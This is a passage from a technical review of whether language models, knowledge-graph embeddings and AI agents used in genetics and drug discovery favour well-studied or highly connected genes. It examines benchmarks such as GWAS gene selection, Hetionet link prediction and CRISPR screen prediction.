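Kafkas and colleagues are more optimistic about language models. They compared GPT-4 with Exomiser, an established program that matches a patient's symptoms against databases of symptoms linked to each gene in humans and mice, and uses networks of interacting proteins. They tested both on 100 variants recently added to ClinVar and 500 from a database of Saudi patients. The table shows how often each method ranked the right gene first.

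| Genes in the list | ClinVar, GPT-4 | ClinVar, Exomiser | Saudi patients, GPT-4 | Saudi patients, Exomiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 89% | 95% | 98% |
| 25 | 85% | 84% | 78% | 66% |
| 50 | 87% | 84% | 68% | 57% |
| 75 | 74% | 82% | 62% | 52% |
| 100 | 70% | 82% | 58% | 59% |

For the ClinVar cases, the researchers took each disease's symptoms from the same source that Exomiser uses, which gave Exomiser an advantage. The Saudi records contain what doctors observed, and on those cases GPT-4 did better than Exomiser for lists of 25 to 75 genes.

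These scores are far above the 31% that GPT-4 achieved with 50 genes in the earlier study, even though both teams used the same version of the model. The patients, prompts and decoys all differed. Kafkas and colleagues drew their decoys at random from all human genes, most of which have no known link to an inherited disease. The other team used genes in which the patient had a suspicious variant.

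With random decoys, choosing the most-studied gene works much better on short lists than on long ones. If the causal gene has more papers than 90% of human genes, it will have more than all four decoys in a list of five about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), but more than all 49 decoys in a list of 50 less than 1% of the time. This strategy alone therefore poorly explains GPT-4's results on long lists. The model must also have matched the symptoms to what it had learned about particular genes.

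But the test covered only links between genes and diseases that were already known. Kafkas and colleagues chose ClinVar variants added after GPT-4's training data ended, so that the model couldn't have seen them. However, another database had already linked the genes containing those variants to the same diseases. The model received a list of genes and a disease's recorded symptoms, not the variants themselves, and it could have learned the gene's link to the disease from older papers.

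One of their prompts for GPT-4 also favored known genes. It included the instruction "Automatically rank all genes on the last rank if no evidence exists". This rule is sensible for most patients, but it puts a gene that nobody has studied at the bottom of the list. However, the same prompt encouraged the use of indirect evidence, such as animal studies and where in the body a gene is active, which could move some little-studied genes up the list.

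No answers had been published for the 32 Saudi families, so GPT-4 could not have learned them. Two experts scored GPT-4's top five genes for plausibility and found 23 good candidates across 16 families, compared with 18 across 11 families for Exomiser. In the five families whose causal gene was known, GPT-4 ranked that gene in the top five for all five families, and Exomiser did so for two. This result is encouraging, but five families are too few for a firm conclusion. The experts' scores are less neutral because they were based on what is known about a gene's function, pathway and effects in animals, so an unstudied gene would have been unlikely to score well even if it were the cause.

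GPT-4's explanations suggest that a model can fill gaps in its knowledge of obscure genes with facts about better-known relatives. It invented a "TOR3A syndrome", apparently using facts about TOR1A, a related gene that does cause a movement disorder. It also seems to have confused MYH4 with MYH14, which is linked to deafness. A model's bias therefore doesn't always lower the rank of obscure genes, and can raise the wrong ones if they have better-known relatives.

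Solved cases are a skewed sample too. Kafkas and colleagues note that about half of patients still lack a molecular diagnosis after sequencing. Doctors can recognise a causal gene much more easily if its function has already been described, so patients with obscure causal genes are probably more common among the unsolved cases. A test built from solved cases leaves these patients out, so neglecting obscure genes barely lowers a model's score.

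### Choosing among neighbouring genes

Genetic association studies often leave several candidate genes near each signal. Choosing among them is a test that depends less on what doctors recognise. In *Large language models identify causal genes in complex trait GWAS*, Shringarpure, Wang and colleagues gave language models the name of a trait and an alphabetical list of the protein-coding genes within 500,000 DNA letters of the strongest signal. The model had to choose one gene, state its confidence and give a short reason.

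Their answer key came from genetics. Most association signals lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes. When a second signal for the same trait came from a variant in the coding sequence of a nearby gene, they took that gene to be the cause of both signals.

The study compared the models with two methods that don't use the text of papers. One picks the gene nearest to the signal. The other, PoPS, looks for features that genes associated with the trait tend to share. The scores below are F-scores, which combine the proportion of a method's answers that are right with the proportion of causal genes it finds. A perfect score is 1.

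| Test set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | PoPS | Nearest gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 641 signals published after April 2023 | 0.66 | – | 0.44 |
| 1,348 signals from an earlier benchmark | 0.60 | 0.50 | – |
| 23 unpublished studies by the company 23andMe | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Claude was well ahead on published studies but only just ahead on unpublished ones. The nearest-gene method scored 0.03 lower on the unpublished signals than on the recent published set, while Claude scored 0.21 lower. This suggests that much of Claude's lead depended on what people had written about the traits and genes in the published set. Shringarpure and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the test data. But Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, after all 641 recent signals had been published, so its training text may have included some of the papers.

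In the unpublished studies, Claude did no worse on signals that had never appeared in the public catalogue (0.48) than on known ones (0.42). Shringarpure and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can generalise. But a signal counted as new if it wasn't closely correlated with any variant in the catalogue, and a new variant can lie beside a gene already widely associated with the trait. PoPS also scored higher than Claude on the new signals (0.52).

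Two tests give good evidence that the models weren't just picking famous genes. When the researchers swapped the trait names at random, the models did much worse, so they must have used the trait. When the researchers removed the causal gene from the list, the number of high-confidence answers fell by 77%, whereas a model that picked genes only by familiarity would have confidently chosen another one.

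This study also comes closest to the missing test, which would sort named genes by paper count. The more papers a causal gene had, the more often the language models identified it correctly. The nearest-gene method showed no such pattern, so signals near well-studied genes weren't simply easier to resolve. PoPS showed the pattern even though it doesn't use the text of papers, perhaps because the features it relies on are better recorded for well-studied genes.

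The pattern fits a model that knows more about well-studied genes, as *SciHorizon-GENE* would lead us to expect, but it doesn't show that the model prefers them to less-studied ones when it has enough information about both. To test that, we would need to check whether, in the model's mistakes, the gene it chose usually had more papers than the gene it passed over.

Shringarpure and colleagues describe one such mistake. For a study of newborns' blood levels of complement component 4, an immune protein, Claude chose the gene C4A every time, which was wrong according to the answer key. They see this as over-reliance on a well-known link. But C4A encodes a form of the protein that the study measured, and its name nearly matches the trait's, so someone who had never read a paper on the gene might also have picked it. C4A may be correct, since the causal genes in the answer key were only inferred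 from nearby variants and had not been confirmed in the laboratory.

The answer key should favour famous genes less than a list of solved patients does, because a variant's association with a trait doesn't depend on how many papers mention the gene. It is still somewhat biased, because it covers only signals with a coding variant nearby, and longer genes have more room for such variants. It therefore leaves out causal genes that act only through changes in their activity.

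Shringarpure and colleagues also report that adding Claude to the nearest-gene method raised its F-score on the recent published signals by 48%, to 0.67, but Claude alone had scored 0.66. Requiring two methods to agree was more useful. The shared answers were right 86% to 89% of the time, although they included only about a third of the causal genes. The nearest-gene method doesn't depend on how famous a gene is, so when it agrees with a language model, the gene has at least some support from outside the literature.

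## Knowledge graphs that favour highly connected genes

Drug companies also look for targets in knowledge graphs, which record links between genes, drugs and diseases. A graph model uses these links to predict others that are probably true but unrecorded. The graph may contain no prose about a gene, but well-studied genes tend to have more recorded links, and therefore a higher degree (the number of links a node has). Bonner, Kirik and colleagues (2021), in *Implications of Topological Imbalance for Representation Learning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, tested how strongly degree influences which genes a model proposes.

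### From links to a ranked list of genes

A graph stores each fact as a triple of head, relation and tail, such as (melanoma, associates, BRAF). An embedding model learns a list of numbers for every node and every type of relation from the graph's links, whereas GenePT derives such lists from text.

TransE, an early model that still performs well, treats each node's numbers as a position and each relation's numbers as a step. If a triple is true, the step from the head should end close to the tail. The score is the distance by which it misses, with a minus sign so that higher is better:

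f(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

Bonner and colleagues used 304 numbers per node, but this example uses two. Suppose melanoma is at (1, 1) and "associates" is the step (2, 0), which leads to the point (3, 1). Gene A, at (3, 2), is 1 unit from that point and scores −1. Gene B, at (6, 5), is 5 units away and scores −5, so gene A is the better candidate. To propose targets, the software ranks every gene by this score, and specialists review the top of the list. In a rheumatoid arthritis project that Bonner and colleagues describe, specialists narrowed 600 genes to 55 for laboratory tests.

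A gene with many links can rank high for almost any disease. Suppose the corresponding points for two other diseases are (−3, 1) and (0, −3). Gene A is about 6 units from each of them. If a gene has links all over the graph, training pulls it in many directions, so it might settle near the middle, at (0, 0), about 3 units from all three points. It would then rank above most genes for each disease, though it would not be the best match for any of them.

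Training probably adds to this advantage. The software makes false triples by replacing one end of a true triple with a random node, then adjusts the numbers until true triples score higher than false ones. Bonner and colleagues used 61 false triples for each true one. If the software drew replacements evenly from all the nodes, each node would replace another more than 2,000 times per pass through the data. A gene with one link would then appear in one true triple and thousands of false ones, while a gene with 10,000 links would appear in 10,000 true ones.

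### Changing a gene's links

The team, mostly from the drug company AstraZeneca, used Hetionet, a public graph that combines 29 sources into about 47,000 nodes and 2.2 million links of 24 types. They concentrated on five diseases: breast cancer (1,159 links), melanoma (944), Parkinson's disease (795), fallopian tube cancer (29) and an eye disease called Fuchs endothelial dystrophy (22).

Genes with more links scored higher for all five diseases, and the same was true across all 137 diseases in Hetionet. The pattern also appeared in four other embedding models and in two other graphs, though it was weaker in one of those graphs. The team then hid some known gene–disease links and checked where TransE ranked the right gene.

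| Result for the hidden links | Genes with fewer than 200 links | Genes with more than 1,000 links |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank of the right gene | 4,354 | 301 |
| Right gene in the top 10 | 1.2% | 11.8% |

This gap could come from a lack of data rather than a bias toward highly connected genes. The two rare diseases provide better evidence of bias, because TransE ranked many highly connected genes above genes whose link to the disease was in its training data. But those diseases had only three and six associated genes, and Bonner and colleagues caution against concluding much from so few.

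The researchers' best evidence comes from changing the Hetionet knowledge graph and retraining the model. TRG, a gene region involved in immune cells, originally had one link and ranked last for both breast cancer and Fuchs endothelial dystrophy. After they gave it random links of the types that Hetionet allows, it ranked near the top for both diseases, even though the new links had no biological meaning.

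The team also examined UBC, a gene for ubiquitin, which cells attach to proteins to mark them for breakdown, among other uses. UBC had nearly 10,000 links, almost ten times as many as any other gene. Of these, 8,789 went to other genes and only one to a disease, yet UBC ranked in the top 100 for every disease in Hetionet. It ranked even higher when the team redirected its links to random nodes of the same types. In OpenBioLink, a graph where several genes have about as many links as UBC, it ranked between 232nd and 3,329th for the five diseases, compared with 23rd to 82nd in Hetionet.

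UBC would make a poor drug target, because interfering with it would disrupt processes throughout the cell. Many of its links probably exist because ubiquitin attaches to a great many proteins, not because UBC is well studied. A model that favours highly connected nodes, called hubs, can therefore make bad suggestions even when the links are accurate.

Removing links was less informative because each deletion removed information as well as lowering a candidate's degree. The top-ranked new candidate fell in the ranking as the team deleted its links. Deleting only its links to other diseases made little difference, perhaps because they were a small share of the total.

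### When degree matters most

Embedding models do learn more than degree. *Benchmarking the impact of data leakage* shuffled the links that record which drugs treat which diseases, while keeping every node's degree the same. It scored models by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point for a right answer in first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on, then averages the points. After the shuffle, RESCAL's score fell from 0.27 to 0.02, and two other models' scores fell from about 0.2 to 0.02. If degree alone had accounted for the original scores, they would have stayed about the same.

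This is compatible with the UBC result, because a model can learn many specific matches between drugs and diseases and still rank UBC in the top 100 for everything. Bonner and colleagues redirected the links of UBC, an extreme hub, and checked whether it stayed near the top. The later test scrambled every treatment link and checked whether the models could still match particular drugs to particular diseases.

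How much a model uses the meaning of the links also depends on how many hubs are in its training data. In *Elucidating the semantics-topology trade-off for knowledge inference-based pharmacological discovery*, researchers corrupted the relation types so that RotatE, another embedding model, could no longer rely on what each link meant. Its performance fell by 23% on Hetionet but by only 2% on a graph that software had extracted from text. When the researchers also thinned out the triples with highly connected nodes, the same corruption reduced its performance by 60% on Hetionet and 22% on the text-derived graph. With the hubs left in, RotatE could apparently do well on the text-derived graph while making almost no use of what the links meant.

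Cattaneo, Bonner and colleagues (2025), in *The role of graph topology*, compared five models on five biomedical graphs and again found that accuracy was higher when the node to be predicted had more links. They also found that more data doesn't necessarily help. Models trained on Hetionet did better than models trained on PharMeBINet, a larger graph that extends Hetionet with other databases, when both were tested on the same links. Indirect routes, such as a drug that binds a gene associated with a disease, helped most when the two nodes to be linked had few links themselves.

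Graph neural networks, which compute each node's numbers from those of its neighbours, can also rely on how many links a node has. In *KG-bench*, a test of models that look for new uses for existing drugs, one such network received no information about the nodes except their links. It still scored 0.82, where random guessing scores 0.5. Nodes in the true pairs had 58.2 links on average, compared with 14.7 in the false pairs, so the network could score well by favouring highly connected nodes. Three other designs did no better than chance without extra information, so this shortcut depends on how the network combines the numbers from neighbouring nodes.

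The choice of statistic can make a score's dependence on degree (a gene's number of connections) look small. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) scored genes by how much they contributed to a network's predictions. Degree explained only 2.3% of the variance in the combined scores, and the paper presents this as a sign that its method had reduced the bias. But the rank correlation between degree and those scores was 0.69 for one version and 0.79 for the other, and the higher figure means that degree accounts for about 62% of the variation in ranks. The rank correlation matters more to scientists because they work down a ranked list.

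### Why some proteins have more recorded partners

A gene's degree depends on how often researchers have looked for its partners as well as on how many it has in the cell, which makes a preference for high-degree genes harder to defend. To find a protein's partners, researchers usually choose it as the "bait" and see which other proteins, the "prey", bind to it. A protein often used as bait therefore has many more chances to gain recorded partners. *Correcting for the study bias associated with protein–protein interaction measurements* distinguishes this study bias from technical bias, such as one method's tendency to detect abundant proteins.

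Blumenthal, Lucchetta and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of power law distributions in protein-protein interaction networks through study bias*, combined 41,862 studies into a network of 471,693 interactions among 17,865 human proteins. How often researchers had used a protein as bait correlated with its number of partners in the network (correlation coefficient 0.57). Researchers might also choose baits because they already know those proteins have many partners, so the correlation can't show which came first.

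The team therefore checked whether testing errors alone could create hubs. In their simulation, no two proteins ever bind to each other, but each test has a 1 in 1,700 chance of wrongly reporting that they do. A protein that serves as bait once, against all 16,777 proteins, gains about ten false partners. One that serves as bait 100 times gains about 960, as long as the database keeps every reported interaction. With the real bait counts, the simulation produced roughly the real number of interactions and a similar pattern, with a few hubs and many proteins with few partners.

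The simulation shows that the many hubs in the recorded network of protein interactions are not good evidence that the real network also has many hubs.

Blumenthal and colleagues also argue that real error rates far exceed the level at which study bias hides the network's true shape. They put that level between about 0.6% and 2.5%, and cite estimated error rates of 10% to 40%. This comparison may be misleading because the published estimates may refer to the share of reported interactions that are false, not the error rate per test. In the paper's example, an error rate of 0.06% per test was enough to produce every interaction, so a rate of 10% per test seems implausible if each bait is tested against thousands of proteins.

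The team's attempts to correct the network are more relevant to drug targets. Disease genes, especially cancer genes, were unusually common among the 50 proteins with the highest uncorrected degree. When the team divided each protein's degree by the number of times it had served as bait, the new top 50 had no significant excess of disease genes. Neither did the top 50 in HuRI, a project that tests most human proteins systematically rather than starting with well-studied ones. A third correction, which counted only interactions that a protein formed as prey, favoured proteins that help others fold, which plausibly do have many partners. The three methods produced different hubs, and the team says it can't prove that any of them removes all the bias.

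Some hubs are probably real. *Dynamics of the discovery process of protein-protein interactions from low content studies* found that researchers tend to return to proteins they have recently studied, but its model could reproduce the fastest-growing hubs only if the underlying network also had hubs. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* names AKT and p53, the protein that TP53 encodes, as hubs that really are central to cell survival.

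### Predicting links from degree alone

Zietz, Himmelstein and colleagues (2024), in *The probability of edge existence due to node degree*, measured how far degree alone can go. They took a network and repeatedly swapped the partners of two links. If gene A has a link to disease B and gene C to disease D, a swap connects A to D and C to B. After many swaps, few of the original links remain, but every node still has as many as before. The share of shuffled networks that link two particular nodes is the probability that degree alone would give them. They found a good approximation:

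P = uv / √((uv)² + (m − u − v + 1)²)

where u and v are the numbers of links the two nodes have and m is the number of links in the network. For example, in a network with 10,000 links, a disease with 100 links has about a 45% chance of a link to a gene with 50, but only a 1% chance of a link to a gene with one.

The team used these probabilities to predict 20 kinds of link in Hetionet. They scored the predictions for each kind by the chance that a linked pair ranks above an unlinked one, and 17 of the 20 scored at least 0.95. This test is partly circular, because the degrees came from the same links. But when the team hid 30% of the links and predicted those, 14 of the 20 still scored above 0.9. Researchers often test graph models by hiding random links, so a model that had learned only degree could score very well.

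The shortcut stopped working when the test data came from a different source than the network. Degrees from STRING, a protein network that draws on the literature, predicted interactions from systematic experiments no better than chance, scoring about 0.5. For links between genes and the proteins that regulate them, the score was 0.59. By comparison, using scientists' earlier co-authorships to predict later ones, where the records are complete, scored 0.75. The systematic experiments have their own biases, but these results are good evidence that a protein's degree in a literature-based network reflects how much it has been studied more than how many partners it has.

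Gillis and Pavlidis had found that degree also accounts for much of the performance in predicting gene function. They ranked genes by their number of partners in a human protein network, ignoring the partners' identities, and used that single ranking to predict membership of every Gene Ontology group. The ranking scored 0.63 on average, where chance is 0.5. GeneMANIA, an established program that used the actual partners, scored 0.70, so degree alone achieved about two-thirds of GeneMANIA's improvement over chance.

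They also used their ranking of genes by number of Gene Ontology terms to predict candidate genes for four conditions. The ranking scored 0.78 for Alzheimer's disease, 0.73 for schizophrenia, 0.73 for Parkinson's disease and 0.71 for autism. GeneMANIA scored 0.02 to 0.04 lower on each, even though the ranking listed genes in the same order for every condition. Well-annotated genes may contribute to more diseases, or researchers may be more likely to nominate them as candidates.

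### A graph that can go back in time

Newer graphs can at least prevent a model from using evidence that didn't exist at the time of a decision. *THBKG* (Siu, Mudaliar and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph with 110,396 nodes and 11.1 million links. Nearly all the links are labelled with the year their evidence changed, so the researchers can rebuild the graph as it stood in any year. They used it to predict which target-disease pairs would advance within three years from Phase II trials, usually the first real test of whether a drug works, to larger Phase III trials. About 9% of the 7,193 test pairs advanced.

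For the study's best models, the ten highest-ranked target-disease pairs in each medical area advanced at 4.3 to 4.5 times the rate of the rest. The ratio was 2.65 for an earlier method that doesn't follow indirect routes through the graph. The improvement came mainly from the 73% of pairs with no recorded biological or literature evidence connecting the target to the disease before the trial.

Most of these targets weren't neglected genes, though. In 98% of all test pairs, the target had already reached Phase II for another disease, so the models were mostly finding new uses for familiar targets. Only 170 pairs involved a target new to Phase II. For those, the best ratio was about 1.2, compared with 0.8 for the earlier method, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. If these pairs advanced at the overall rate, only about 16 would have advanced, which is too few to tell whether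 the models help.

Siu and colleagues warn that their model "sits inside the loop it learns from". Companies choose targets using the existing evidence, and the model then learns from those choices as if they were the right answers, so it could reinforce the field's existing focus rather than broaden it. They didn't test whether the model overrates genes with many papers, but the graph's contents support their concern. Genetic evidence grew roughly a hundredfold between 2005 and 2025, yet the share of dated links that came from targets and diseases appearing together in papers rose from 61% to 66%.

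### Making rarely linked genes count in the score

Ordinary test scores give a model little reason to do well on genes with few links, because hubs supply so many of the test questions. Moon and Ko give each question a weight that falls as the right answer becomes more popular:

w = 1 / (ε + d)^β

Here d is the number of training links that include the right answer, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and β sets the strength of the discount. When β is 0, every question counts equally. When β is 0.8, a question whose answer has 1,000 links counts about 1/250 as much as one whose answer has a single link. This setting moved RotatE from last to first on the graph of English words, though it led by only 0.375 to 0.368.

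In *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion*, Moon, Kang and Ko (2026) extend the method to account for how often a node appears with a particular relation. They argue that people who use graphs for drug discovery usually want new facts about rare diseases and little-studied genes, rather than more confirmation of familiar ones. A strong discount suits that goal, but there is no correct value of β, and a high value makes the score depend on a few questions about obscure nodes. The test links also come from the same uneven records. Reporting results separately for nodes with few and many links, as Bonner and colleagues suggest, is simpler and avoids having to choose β.

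### The case for favouring well-supported links

Some developers deliberately give more weight to links supported by more publications. *Large Language Models Meet Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Mechanistically Grounded Therapeutic Prioritization* (Wei, Day and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, DrugKLM, which looks for new uses for existing drugs. Its developers trained one embedding model on the links alone and another that also used the amount of published support for each link. On a list of 1,145 known treatments for 91 diseases, the first model found 57.0% and the second 62.2%. Merging their results raised the figure to 67.9%, though it couldn't have lowered it, since merging can only add drugs.

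There is a good reason to give more weight to links with more evidence. One link may come from a single sentence that software misread, and another from 40 papers. Treating them as equally reliable would be fairer to obscure genes, but only by giving errors more weight too. The protein simulation shows how quickly isolated errors can build a false hub, and Bonner and colleagues themselves suggest filtering links by confidence.

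The higher score is weaker support because the test used known treatments. People write papers about a drug and a disease because the drug treats the disease, so giving published links extra weight should help a model find known treatments, whether or not it helps find new ones. A stricter test would use only papers published before each treatment was known, which THBKG's dated links would allow.

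Giving extra weight to a well-supported link is also different from favouring well-connected nodes. In DrugKLM's next stage, a language model scores each candidate using evidence about the drug, its genes and the affected pathways. This stage gave lower scores to lomustine and carmustine, two older chemotherapies that have many links in the graph and that doctors have used against many cancers. TxGNN, a graph neural network for the same task, more often ranked such drugs highly.

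DrugKLM instead favoured drugs such as vemurafenib, which blocks the mutated BRAF protein that drives some melanomas. Its list is more specific to the disease, but it doesn't bring in neglected genes, since BRAF is one of the best-known targets in melanoma. When experts reviewed the top 30 drugs from each system for five cancers, TxGNN's lists had more candidates with few studies in that cancer. Wei and colleagues attribute this to TxGNN's focus on rare and under-studied diseases.

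## AI systems that choose which genes to test

Most tests of knowledge graphs hide a recorded link and check whether a model can recover it, so a gene that nobody has studied can almost never be the right answer. An unstudied gene can be the right answer in a CRISPR screen, because the experiment tests most genes whether or not any paper mentions them. Screens are noisy and can miss real hits, but the noise shouldn't depend much on how many papers cover a gene.

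Laboratories can also use such predictions to choose which genes to test. *Biology-in-the-loop* explains that a full screen is often impossible, for instance when the measurement works on only a few genes at a time. Researchers then test a fraction of the genes, often over several rounds.

### Predicting the hits of a screen

The drug company Genentech released *AssayBench* in May 2026. It contains 1,920 ranking problems from 1,584 CRISPR screens, because a screen that looks for both increases and decreases in a trait can produce more than one problem. For each problem, a model receives a written description of the cells, the method of altering genes, any drug treatment, the trait, and the threshold for a hit. It has to return 100 genes, strongest expected hits first.

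The main score rewards a model for finding hits and ranking the strongest ones first. A hit adds up to 1 point, depending on its strength, and a gene with the opposite effect subtracts points. The score divides each gene's points by log₂(i + 1), where i is its place in the list, so a hit in third place earns half of what it would in first place, and a hit in 100th place earns about 15%. Dividing the total by the highest possible total for that screen gives a raw score, s.

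A random list does better in a screen with many hits than in one with few. The developers correct for this with

adjusted score = (s − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the raw score they would expect from a random list. For example, if a model earns 20% of the possible points and a random list would earn 5%, the adjusted score is 0.15 / 0.95, or about 0.158. Random picks score 0 and a perfect list scores 1.

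Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average score of any single model, 0.157, followed by GPT-5.4 with 0.147. The baseline that ranks genes by past hits scored 0.133. Since Gemini and the baseline found almost the same proportion of hits, Gemini's advantage probably came from ranking stronger hits higher. It also picked fewer genes with the opposite effect, 1.6% of its list compared with 2.9% of the baseline's.

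Gemini's score of 0.157 is better than it looks, because even two runs of the same experiment disagree too much for any method to get close to 1. When the developers used the top genes from one run to predict another, the score was nearly twice Gemini's. They also calculated that a method would score 0.292 if it could choose, with hindsight, the most useful earlier screen and copy its top genes. Old screens therefore contain a good deal of information that Gemini's picks didn't reflect.

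All the models picked too many disease-associated genes. GPT models also picked too many genes involved in cell division, and Gemini models picked too many involved in development. The paper's text doesn't give the size of these excesses. Genentech's *Gene-set bias*, an interactive version of the paper's chart, compares each model's 100 picks with the 100 strongest true hits.

The models presumably learned from much the same scientific literature, so the literature alone can't explain the excesses that differ between GPT and Gemini. It better explains the excess of disease-associated genes that they share. But disease-associated genes are only a rough substitute for well-studied genes, and an excess of them doesn't show whether models amplify the skew in their training text, because nobody has compared the models' picks with that text.

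*Biology-in-the-loop* reports that language models pick too few developmental genes compared with all human genes, whereas *AssayBench* reports that Gemini picks too many compared with the true hits. Both results can be right if developmental genes are even rarer among the hits than among Gemini's picks.

### Memorised results, famous genes and essential genes

A language model could score well on these screens without reasoning about the experiment. Its training data may have included the published results. It may favour well-studied genes, which are hits somewhat more often than obscure ones. Or it may name essential genes, which cells need to survive and which are hits in many screens. Only a preference for well-studied genes would be the bias this report examines, so it is worth measuring how much of the model's score the other two explain.

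Essential genes explain the baseline's score much better than they explain the language models' scores. *Biology-in-the-loop*, a follow-up by largely the same Genentech team, used a standard list of 1,827 genes that most human cell lines need. The baseline ranked genes by how often they had been hits in any earlier screen, and 99% of the hits it found were on that list. The figure was 19% for random picks and 31% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini does lean towards essential genes, though most of its hits were other genes.

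The evidence for memorisation is mixed. Gemini 3 Pro scored better on highly cited screens, which suggests some memorisation, and *AssayBench* found that citations also accounted for most of the apparent effect of a screen's age. The paper also points to the language models' lower scores on the 19 newest screens.

| | Adjusted score, older test screens | Adjusted score, new screens | Share of picks that were hits, older | Share of picks that were hits, new |
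|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.157 | 0.111 | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.147 | 0.098 | 20% | 22% |
| Past hit frequency | 0.133 | 0.089 | 22% | 19% |

But the baseline's score fell by a third, slightly more than Gemini's. The baseline counts only hits from screens published before 2021, so it can't have memorised either set. The new screens were probably harder to predict. They come from only five publications, and 17 of the 19 measure molecular signals inside cells, compared with about 12% of the older test screens. Gemini's picks also included slightly more hits on the new screens than on the old ones.

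A small neural network trained on the old screens improved on the new ones, from 0.057 to 0.066, which makes the language models' decline look more like a sign of memorisation, but the network's score was very low to begin with. Memorisation may well have helped the language models on famous screens, but the drop on new screens is weak evidence for it. The *AssayBench* developers say on the project page that they will keep adding recent screens, which should eventually allow a better test.

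A preference for famous genes is harder to isolate, because simply knowing more about those genes would also produce an excess of disease genes.

### Learning from results or following the prior

A prior that favours well-studied genes would matter less if the model could correct it. When a laboratory tests genes in rounds, it can give the model the results of each round, and a model that learns from failed picks should move on to less obvious candidates.

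*BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that prompts a language model for a batch of genes to test, adds the results to the prompt and requests the next batch. The paper compares it with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses the model's predictions and their uncertainty to choose the next experiments. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent did 21% better on average across six datasets, and 46% better when the task was to find non-essential genes. But it might have done better because it started with more knowledge, not because it learned from the results.

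*LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) tested whether an AI agent learns from experimental results or relies on prior knowledge. The researchers shuffled the outcomes among the tested genes, so the model might read that a real hit had failed. In each of five datasets, the agent chose 128 genes per round for five rounds, from more than 18,000 candidates. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it found an average of 53 hits per dataset with true results and 54 with shuffled ones. Random picks would have found roughly 30, so Claude's prior knowledge was useful, but the experimental results added nothing. Two smaller models also did no better with true results than with shuffled ones.

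Gupta and colleagues also report that older statistical methods consistently beat the agent. This was nearly always true when the agent used a smaller model, but on three of the five datasets, the agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more hits than any statistical method they list.

In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (2026), Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues at the company Owkin found that a newer model does learn from feedback. They used data from Cell Painting, in which researchers stain cells with fluorescent dyes and photograph them, and software measures thousands of features, such as the texture of the nucleus. In each of ten rounds, an agent picked 100 genes from about 8,000, trying to find those that changed a given feature when switched off. The team repeated this ten times for each of ten features.

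| How the genes were chosen | Average hits among 1,000 genes |
|---|---|
| At random | 11.0 |
| Statistical method using a protein network | 19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no results | 20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, true results | 21.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no results | 20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, shuffled results | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, true results | 29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, true results, image details and a list of hypotheses | 31.4 |

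The two Claude models had equally good priors, but only the newer one, Sonnet 4.6, gained much from results. One reason is that the older model often ignored the list of available genes. About 45% of its suggestions were real genes missing from the dataset, compared with 9% for Sonnet 4.6, and the software replaced such suggestions with random picks. The problem grew over the rounds, as the older model fell back on genes it already associated with the topic. Wainrib and colleagues acknowledge that the two models also differ in other ways, so this may not be the whole explanation.

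Sonnet 4.6 mostly used the results to find genes related to its hits. If one protein in a group that works together was a hit, it proposed the rest of the group. On one feature where this worked well, true results raised the average from 17 hits to 43, while on another they raised it only from 13 to 14. The software also helped by listing the most common opening letters in the names of successful genes, since genes in the same family often share those letters.

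This kind of learning is unlikely to help the most obscure genes. A hit in ATP6V1A points to the other ATP6V genes, which encode parts of the same molecular pump, but a name like C1orf106 offers no such clue. Wainrib and colleagues say that the simpler agent could propose only genes with a known connection to a hit. Their more elaborate agent could also group genes by their effects on the images, without using any literature, but it found only two more hits on average.

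### How much results add in CRISPR screens

*Biology-in-the-loop*, from September 2026, tested more models on a new benchmark, AssayBench-Loop. For each of 20 genome-wide CRISPR screens, each model picked 100 genes in each of ten rounds. The team measured enrichment, the number of hits a model found divided by the number expected from random picks. If 1% of genes are hits, 1,000 random picks should include 10, so a model that finds 47 has an enrichment of 4.7.

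The team withheld results instead of shuffling them, so the model still saw which genes it had already picked but not whether they were hits. This is a cleaner test because false results can mislead a model, as they seem to have misled Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro's enrichment fell only from 4.71 to 4.38. Random picks have an enrichment of 1, so Gemini kept about 91% of its advantage over chance without seeing any results. For the other four models tested both ways, enrichment fell by 0.28 to 0.35.

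Language models therefore learn from results, but in these screens they rely mostly on prior knowledge. The benchmark probably exaggerates this reliance, because the team only included screens on which Gemini 3 Pro had already scored at least 0.05 in *AssayBench*, which excluded screens where prior knowledge was useless.

This may also be why results helped so much more in the Owkin experiment. Scientists have written a lot about which genes control inflammation or resistance to a drug, but very little about which genes alter a particular texture in a photograph. Without results, Sonnet 4.6 found less than twice as many hits as random picks did on the Cell Painting features, whereas Gemini found more than four times as many as random picks did in the CRISPR screens. A model with a weaker prior has more to learn from results. If this explains the difference, models will adjust least on the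 topics with the most literature, where a bias towards well-studied genes is also most likely.

### A narrower search

*Biology-in-the-loop* reproduces the first batch of genes that one language model chose for a screen in neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. The screen looked for genes that protect the cancer cells from RSL3, a drug that kills them by blocking the protein GPX4. Of the 99 genes in the batch, 12 were hits, including GPX4 itself, compared with about 5% of all genes in the screen. But the batch also included eight genes from the COQ family, none of which was a hit, and ten from the CHMP family, only one of which was.

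The team measured how widely models search by sorting genes into 186 groups of biological pathways. They calculated an effective number of groups

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of picks in group i. If a model divides its picks equally among ten groups, the effective number is 10. If half are in one group and a quarter in each of two others, it is 2.8 rather than 3, because the split is uneven.

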